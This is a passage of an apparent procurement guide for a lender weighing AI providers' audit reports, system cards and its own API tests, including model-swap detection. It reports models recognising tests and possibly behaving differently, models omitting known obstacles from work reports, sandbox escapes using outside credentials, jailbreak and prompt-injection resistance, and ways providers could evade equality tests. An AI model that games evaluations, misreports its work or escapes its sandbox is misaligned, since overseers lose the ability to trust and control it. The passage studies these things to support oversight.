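### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents support

OpenAI says its SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the security, availability, confidentiality and privacy of its API and its ChatGPT products for business. It also says it holds ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 certificates for the management systems that support the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

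OpenAI is less clear about ISO 42001. It describes an AI management system that covers both its products and its models, but a company can run such a system without certifying it. The table for enterprise products in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, but not ISO 42001. OpenAI may well hold a certificate that the table leaves out, so the lender should ask for the certificate and the certifier's name.

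Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. Anthropic describes Schellman as an accredited certification body, which means another organisation has checked its competence to certify. Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system", but the lender would need the certificate itself to see which activities and offices it covers.

The table below compares OpenAI's 2025 SOC 2 report and Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate with the lender's four claims. The comparison is for a lender that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI column is based on the company's public summary of its report, and the Anthropic column on what the standard requires.

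| Claim | OpenAI's SOC 2 report | Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The provider handles the lender's data as promised | Supports it directly, for the controls tested from January to June 2025 | Touches it indirectly, through rules on how the company manages data for AI |
| The model behaves acceptably in the lender's use | Leaves it untouched | Touches it indirectly; the developer has a process for assessing risks, but the lender sees no test results |
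| The training data were lawful and suitable | Leaves it untouched, except perhaps for controls that keep customers' data out of training | Touches it indirectly; the standard has controls on where data come from and how good they are |
| The model served is the one that was tested | Touches it indirectly, through controls on changes to the service | Touches it indirectly, through records of development and release |

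Even on data handling, the lender has to read the full report. The public summary lists confidentiality and privacy, but it doesn't show whether the auditor tested the deletion of API data or found any exceptions. In the full report, the lender should look for the promise it cares about, the auditor's test of that promise, and the result.

Change management, which falls under the security criteria, is the part of the report relevant to the claim about which model is running. An auditor might sample 30 changes to the service, including the release of a new model, and find that a manager approved each one. But the lender still would not learn whether the weights in service were the ones the developer had tested unless the auditor compared the two.

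OpenAI's summary does not list processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Adding it would probably do little to improve the model's answers, because the auditor would measure the service against OpenAI's own commitments, and OpenAI doesn't promise accurate answers. But it could be a good way to test whether requests reach the model named in the contract and whether bills match usage. An auditor with access to the provider's records could check both fairly easily, and customers with enough bargaining power should ask for audits to include processing integrity.

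### When the report itself is unreliable

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous author alleged that auditors had not done so for many reports prepared with the help of Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get ready for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accuses the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds an allegation that Delve generated identical audit reports for different customers.

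Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It attributes the similar wording to standard templates and describes its ready-made board minutes and policies as starting points for customers to edit. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he says the company is removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits and halting automation that touches auditors' work. He also alleges that the posts rest partly on fabricated claims and on data stolen in a cyberattack.

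By April, Delve had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, calls this a removal and reports that Delve's other founder described it as "parting ways". The many news outlets and law firms covering the dispute mostly repeat the anonymous author's claims and Delve's denials, so the central accusation of fabrication remains unproven.

Delve's own account of its process still raises questions. Delve says customers get a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls. This may be harmless if the draft contains only the system description, which management is supposed to write anyway, but it would be a serious problem if the draft already contained test results. Delve also lets customers choose an auditor from its own network, and those firms may not want to upset a company that sends them clients.

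The lender would have trouble spotting a fabricated report, because copied wording is obvious to somebody comparing 50 reports but a customer usually has only one. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking who performed the audit, whether they had conflicts of interest and whether the findings make sense, and looking further into any claim of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations. The lender could also look up the accountant's licence and ask the provider for permission to speak to the auditor. If the auditor can't explain how it tested deletion or which systems it looked at, the lender should not rely on the report.

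These checks are probably most worthwhile for the smaller companies in the supply chain. Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced they were leaving Delve, and all three sell products that use AI models. Their leaving doesn't show that their security was poor. But a lender that buys its complaints software from a start-up may have a sound report on the model developer's API and a worthless one on the start-up, whose machines also handle every complaint letter. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing liability and regulators.

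## What do developer-run evaluations tell a customer?

A security report or ISO certificate gives the lender almost no evidence about how a model will treat a borrower's complaint. But the developer has usually tested the model's behaviour, and large developers publish results in a system card, a report on a new model's evaluations, known weaknesses and safeguards. Anyone can read a system card without a contract or confidentiality agreement, but most of it has little to do with late fees.

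### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. OpenAI tested how Astra responds to harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection (planted instructions, which a complainant might hide in a letter). According to the card's contents list, OpenAI also tested answers to health questions, factual errors, deception of users and conduct in realistic work environments. OpenAI has since released a newer flagship, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

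Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic tested whether the model could help with weapons, hacking and AI research. It also tested the model for bias, political even-handedness, child safety and its handling of conversations about mental health. Some tests involved agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions as well as write answers.

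| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions, health, factual errors, misbehaviour by agents | Weapons, hacking, harmful requests, bias, misuse of agents, planted instructions | Refund proposals that follow the lender's policy |
| Version | The model at launch, with appendices on related models added later | The model before launch, plus a variant with reduced safety training for a simulated influence campaign | The version behind the API today |
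| Safeguards | Off in the main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks | Production safeguards off in the tests of agents | On, as in the service it buys |
| Tools | Plugins, web browsing and workplace software | A coding tool and control of a computer | The lender's own software, which adds the policy and account history |

Developers have good reason to test a model with its safeguards switched off, because they want to know how it behaves without them. The results should overstate the risk of misuse, since filters in the live service catch some of what the model lets through. But filters also block legitimate requests by mistake. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on reducing false alarms. A lender could therefore see refusals that never appeared in tests of the model alone.

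The scores are also poor forecasts of everyday error rates. OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A lender can use the scores to compare Astra with its predecessor, but not to estimate how often Astra will misjudge a complaint.

Neither developer could test its model with the lender's refund policy or instructions. The cards also give few details about how the models were built. OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information, but does not name any dataset. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of two earlier Anthropic models as undisclosed, even though Anthropic published a lengthy system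 card for them.

### From "the developer tested it" to "it will work here"

Suppose the developer reports excellent results. To conclude that the model will treat borrowers acceptably, the lender has to assume that:

- the version it reaches through the API is the version the developer tested;
- the settings, safeguards and surrounding software are the same;
- the test inputs resemble its own letters;
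- the developer has reported the results honestly and completely;
- the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

All five assumptions have failed, or come close to failing, for well-known models.

### Which version the developer tested

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta disclosed the experimental label in its announcement, so a careful reader could have spotted the difference, but a business that chose Maverick for its second place got a different model from the one that earned that rank.

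A model's safeguards can affect its behavior as much as its weights do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI supplied several variants with the same weights but different safeguards. An early variant with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests to help evade screening, whereas every variant with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every such request. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" could therefore have been true or badly wrong, depending on the variant.

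Testers sometimes receive an early version of a model that differs from the product. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

A customer who calls the right model may still get an answer from another one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stricter safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and from Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic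 discloses this, so it isn't a model swap. But if a filter misclassified a letter about a hacked bank account as a request for hacking advice, a model that the lender had never tried might propose the refund.

A system card can also become outdated. OpenAI says that its cards describe safety metrics "at launch", in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Developers can change a service after that, and sometimes publish an addendum when they do. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had first documented only in September. A lender using either model would have to read both documents.

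### Settings and test setups

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that passes the model information, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out its actions. Suppose a tester gives one model the same puzzles twice. The model scores 60% with a plain harness that the tester uses for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that the developer designed to help its model keep track of long tasks.

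Both scores would be accurate. The first would be fairer for comparing models, and the second would indicate what this model can do with software built for it. But a customer who saw only the 95% wouldn't know that 35 percentage points of it depended on the harness. The lender's complaints software is a harness too, and no developer has tested a model with it. If the software cuts off the account history after 20 entries, the model could miss the payment the complaint is about, however well it scored elsewhere.

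Customers can also choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More reasoning costs more and usually takes longer. In an August 2026 document on updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect the vast majority of use, and its capability assessments at the highest, to find the limit of what the models can do. Both choices suit their purposes, but a lender that uses a low setting to save money shouldn't expect the model to perform as well as it did in the capability tests, and the safety results may not carry over to a higher setting.

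### What a clean test result can establish

Suppose the developer ran 1,000 tests and the model failed none of them. The true failure rate, $p$, might still be above zero. If each test is independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

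The data are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If the lender runs all its incoming messages through the model, making 200,000 calls a month, a 0.3% rate would mean about 600 failures a month. The real number may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 600.

Reducing the bound takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident of averaging no more than ten failures a month, the lender would need to show a failure rate below 0.005%, which would require about 60,000 tests without a failure. Three failures in 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.77%, or roughly 1,550 failures a month.

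This arithmetic works only if the test inputs are like a random sample of the lender's messages. Suppose that 5% of the messages, or 10,000 a month, are in poor English, and that the developer's tests included none like them. The clean result then puts no limit on failures in that group. The model could get a tenth of those messages wrong, adding 1,000 failures a month, and still have passed every test. Another 60,000 tests on well-written messages wouldn't reveal those failures.

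Developers' tests of planted instructions come closest to something the lender needs. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%. If 2,000 of the lender's messages contained attacks of similar quality, about four would succeed, compared with about 75 at the older rate. But OpenAI based these tests on GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist. A borrower who invents a different kind of attack might succeed more often. An attacker can also keep trying, which is why OpenAI's tests of longer jailbreak conversations count the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

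Tests may also miss a fault because nobody designed one to look for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in offline evaluations and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreement and released the update.

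If a lender used a model with that fault, the model might propose refunds to the borrowers who argued most insistently and agree with any case handler who suggested a rejection. OpenAI would not have found either problem by repeating its existing tests, because they measured other things.

### How much developers disclose

System cards contain many unflattering results about the developers' own models. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in its agent tests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) commends OpenAI for plainly reporting that its newer models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. Customers have some reason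 to trust a company that publishes results like these.

Honest developers still make mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the only questions Anthropic had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, were in the public training set. Anthropic later issued a correction saying that it had also trained on public test questions. This didn't invalidate the reported scores, because they came from a separate set that Anthropic did not train on. Outsiders would probably have struggled to find either error, because the evidence was in the companies' internal records.

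A developer can also mislead readers without publishing any false numbers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before it launched Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates how good a model is, even if all the variants are equally good. If random variation in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equal variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many variants the developer tested.

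Readers of developer-run evaluations often lack details of how the tests were done. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that system cards can give few details of how a company reached its results, and quotes Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce calling transparency "quite poor overall". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity in key areas" and lists testing before release among the subjects on which information is lacking.

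The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build and test their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had revised their criteria and assessed a somewhat different group of companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score doesn't mean that a model works well, since a company could fully disclose that its model handles complaints badly.

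In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But where a policy doesn't provide for internal audit, a customer has no particular reason to think that anyone outside the testing team checked the numbers in the system card.

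### Models that recognise tests

A model that notices signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or a file that seems planted, might behave differently. To detect this, OpenAI searches Astra's chain of thought for "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the answer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in an evaluation, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

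These measurements could easily be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already did so, and expects future versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about their graders obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave better when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that such tests can help a customer compare two models, although the evidence comes from one company's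 study of one kind of behaviour. The tests are less useful for estimating the actual failure rate, since the rates in tests and in use were different.

Test recognition probably has little effect on most errors that concern the lender. A model that can't follow a confusing letter will presumably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. Recognition could have more effect on whether the model reports problems with its own work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might write a confident summary of a complaint without mentioning that it couldn't open the attached bank statement. If it discloses such problems more often when it suspects a test, OpenAI's tests would underestimate how often case handlers receive such summaries.

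### Why customers should still read the results

Developers can start testing much earlier than anyone else. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release, which left little time to find a fault and have OpenAI fix it. OpenAI, by contrast, can watch for misbehaviour throughout training and change the training in response. By the time the lender can run its first complaint through the API, the developer has made most of the decisions that determine how the model behaves.

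Developers can also run tests that would be far too large for most customers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Coding is very different from handling complaints, but few lenders could gather this much evidence about how often an agent oversteps its permissions.

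Developers can use their knowledge of the system to design better tests. They know which faults appeared during training, and they can build variants without the usual safety training to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic did this when it simulated an influence campaign. Customers can't build such variants through an API, where refusals may hide the model's abilities.

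Some tests are also too dangerous to publish in full. A developer that released its best questions and answers about making a biological weapon would be publishing instructions. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. A customer has to accept some secrecy, even though it means taking the developer's word for more of the result.

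Researchers who know the weaknesses of these tests still find them useful. Stosz told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about its models' safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. He also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

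The lender can best use a system card to choose between models and to decide what to test itself. If a developer reports that a new model resists planted instructions better but conceals obstacles more often, the lender could give the model complaints with missing pages and unreadable attachments, and count how often its summaries mention the problem.

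## What can a customer learn by testing through the API?

Once the lender can send requests to a hosted model, it can test the model on complaints it has received, without the provider's help. A careful test gives better evidence about the model's refund proposals than any certificate or system card. API requests can also give some evidence of whether the provider is serving the model it promised, but that evidence is harder to get and easier to misread.

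### Building a test from old complaints

The lender needs cases with answers that its staff agree on. It could draw 500 complaints at random from last year's files and have two experienced case handlers decide each one separately, without seeing the model's proposal. A third handler would settle disagreements. The outcome on file isn't enough, because the original handler may have got it wrong. If the two handlers disagree on 6% of complaints, the right answer to those is debatable, so matching 97% of the answers isn't clearly better than matching 94%.

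A random sample will contain few letters of the rarer kinds. The lender could add 100 letters in poor English and 100 with missing pages, and report these results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate. It should also set some complaints aside until the end, because if staff adjust the instructions until the model does well on a set of complaints, its score on that set will overstate how well it does on others.

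The test should cover the whole application. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft about AI agents at banks, argues that a bank should test the system it has deployed, in its own environment. It identifies a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, access permissions, hosting platform, accountable owner and date. The lender should therefore feed each letter into its own software with the real policy and account history. If it pasted letters straight into the model, it would miss faults in the software, such as one that cuts off the account history.

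The case handlers are part of the application too. If approval logs show that staff accept proposals without considering them, Hsu and colleagues would reject a claim that people control the system. The lender could put 50 wrong proposals in a practice queue and count how many the handlers catch. It could also adopt the draft's rule that missing a minimum safety standard outweighs a good average. Under that rule, a model that obeyed a planted instruction to recommend a full refund would fail, even with a match rate of 95%.

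The same complaint can get a refund on Monday and a rejection on Tuesday, because the model usually picks each token partly at random. Results can still vary at the lowest randomness setting because, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the calculations also vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch. The lender should therefore run each complaint several times. If a complaint gets three refunds and two rejections, the borrower's result depends on luck, and the lender may prefer to send such complaints to a person. But the lender learns less from running 100 complaints five times each than from running 500 different complaints once.

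Providers typically offer model names that each refer to one fixed version. The lender should test and use a fixed version, record the settings and instructions with each result, and repeat the test after every change. Providers don't promise in their standard contracts to keep a version running, so the lender should compare the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

### How many cases the test needs

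Suppose 2% of the model's proposals are seriously wrong, and the lender wants to know whether an update has raised this to 4%. If it tests at the 5% level, it will raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. If the test has 80% power, it will detect a real rise from 2% to 4% four times out of five. The number of cases it needs in each period is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140,$$

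where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates before and after the update, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.

With 500 complaints in each period, the lender would miss the doubling slightly more than half the time. But 500 would be enough to detect a fall in the match rate from 91% to 84%, which takes about 350 per period.

Agreeing on the answers is probably the main expense. If two handlers each spend ten minutes on a complaint, 1,140 complaints take 380 hours of staff time. The lender can reuse the answers until its refund policy changes. Testing the old and new versions on the same complaints also makes the comparison more sensitive, because the lender can see which individual proposals went from right to wrong. In the best case, where the new version repeats every old error and only adds new ones, about 400 complaints would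 be enough.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the lender made 12 independent comparisons in a year when nothing changed, it would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm. The lender should therefore run a larger test after an alarm before it considers changing supplier.

### Is it the promised model?

A good match rate doesn't show which model produced the answers. Zhou and colleagues formally define service integrity as meeting two conditions. The served model's distribution of answers must differ from the contracted model's by no more than an agreed amount, $D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon$, and the charge must match the tokens used, $c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x))$.

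The comparison covers everything the model generates under the published settings, including hidden reasoning. A provider that made the model generate unnecessary hidden reasoning would therefore breach the condition on answers, even if it counted those tokens accurately. To enforce the definition, a lender would need a contract that specifies how to measure $D$ and how large $\epsilon$ may be.

Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, only model equality testing lets customers check service integrity on their own. It tests the answers they receive but does not check whether they were billed correctly.

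### How model equality testing works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests an API by comparing a sample of its answers with a sample from the genuine weights.

1. The tester chooses some prompts. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used sets of 25 extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester runs the genuine weights and collects an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. This is the reference sample.
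3. The tester sends the same prompts to the API with the same settings, and collects the same number of answers.
4. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages these counts over pairs of reference answers ($\bar{k}_{RR}$), pairs of API answers ($\bar{k}_{AA}$) and mixed pairs ($\bar{k}_{RA}$).
5. The tester calculates the distance between the two samples, $\bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{AA} - 2\bar{k}_{RA}$.
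6. The tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the API serves something different.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average. If the API serves the same model, two API answers should also agree at about 12 positions, as should a mixed pair, so the distance is about $12 + 12 - 2 \times 12 = 0$. If the API serves a compressed copy whose answers are more repetitive, two API answers might agree at 16 positions and a mixed pair at 13. The distance is then $12 + 16 - 2 \times 13 = 2$, and shuffling shows whether chance could easily produce a distance that large.

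Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered versions of five models. Some were quantised, which means their weights were stored less precisely to save memory, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones, a difference that many users accept. When comparing entirely different models, the test detected every swap except some between members of Meta's Llama family.

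In summer 2024, researchers audited 31 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, from nine companies that served Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The researchers set a fairly strict standard, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Some endpoints were about as far from the genuine model as a different company's model would be. Each audit cost less than $1.

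The finding doesn't show that the providers of the 11 endpoints were dishonest. A provider might have quantised the model, watermarked its output or implemented a setting incorrectly, and customers would want to know about any of these. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says the researchers shared nothing with the providers before publication.

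### Closed models and resellers

The test depends on the reference sample in step 2. Anyone with suitable hardware can download Llama's weights and produce this sample, but the lender can't do so for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Without a genuine sample, the lender can use the test only to detect changes from answers it saved earlier.

A lender that buys a closed model through a reseller can also compare it with the model on the developer's own API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask both services simple questions, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the pattern of answers can help identify the model. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, they detected most of the complete swaps with five questions and 250 requests. For the four models whose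 costs they estimated, an audit cost less than five cents once they had stored the reference answers.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, because the reseller might have added hidden instructions or changed a setting. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes like these can cause a mismatch for some models. The lender should ask the reseller about its configuration before accusing it of fraud.

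*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to three unofficial resellers, and reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official model's on math and science tests. But the paper warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the official model. The method also assumes that the developer's own API serves the model it claims to, so it can't help a lender that doubts the developer.

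### How a provider could hide a swap

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether customers could catch a provider that was trying to deceive them. Asking the model what it is works badly. The answers usually included the model's family and developer but not its size or whether the provider had quantised it, and a hidden instruction could make a model give another model's name.

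Cai and colleagues trained software to distinguish text written by quantised models from text written by the originals, but it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were also nearly identical. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

Model equality testing was more sensitive with larger models, but a provider could defeat it by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. When a quantised model supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would have flagged the genuine model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The lender's complaints are harder to recognise than a public benchmark, so there is good reason to keep them private.

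The lender's own test measures the service it receives, even if that service mixes answers from different models, but a small share of answers from a worse model changes the error rate only slightly. If the genuine model had a 2% error rate and a cheaper model with a 4% rate answered a fifth of the complaints, the overall rate would be 2.4%. The lender would need about 21,000 cases in each period to detect that rise with 80% power.

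### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could pick. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. These carry much more information than the chosen token, because a slight change to the weights may change the probabilities without changing the answer. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone, but proving a model's identity with them requires a reference copy of the weights.

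Customers can detect changes without a reference copy. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record its log probabilities. They average these over several requests and compare the averages from different periods, using the same kind of shuffling as in model equality testing. In experiments on small public models, they could often detect a single step of further training. They estimate that hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

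They also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so the 37 changes may include many harmless ones. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers.

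Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a hosted model by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the answer. They send short prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that get different answers. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to get two answers may then get only one. Over 23 days, they detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token.

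A lender could run either method daily for almost nothing and rerun its complaints through the model whenever the method flags a change. Only the complaints can show whether the change matters to borrowers.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

A model's answers can get worse without anyone changing its weights or deceiving customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

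| Fault | What customers got | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Worse answers, because some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | From 5 August; Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers | Occasional stray tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic gives no figure |
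| Compiler bug | Poorly chosen words, because the software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; Anthropic also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September | Anthropic gives no figure |

The averages don't show how widely the effects differed between customers. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults didn't affect customers on third-party platforms. A lender should therefore test the model through the same platform it uses for real complaints.

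Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. It says these failed to detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so overall scores barely changed. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live service.

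The lender would probably have missed the early stage too. If half of the misrouted answers were wrong, which is only a guess, an error rate of 2% would have risen to about 2.4%. Stray Thai characters would have been much easier to catch, since a few lines of code can check every live answer for unexpected characters. Official notices came late. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

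### When a change voids earlier results

Each test result needs an expiry date and a list of events that make it expire sooner, as Hsu and colleagues propose. They distinguish changes that void a result from those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect. Their examples of material changes include model updates, new tools, wider access permissions and weaker controls. No supervisor requires these rules, but the lender could adopt a simple version.

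| Change | What happens to earlier results | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| The lender moves to a new model version | Void | Reruns every test before the move |
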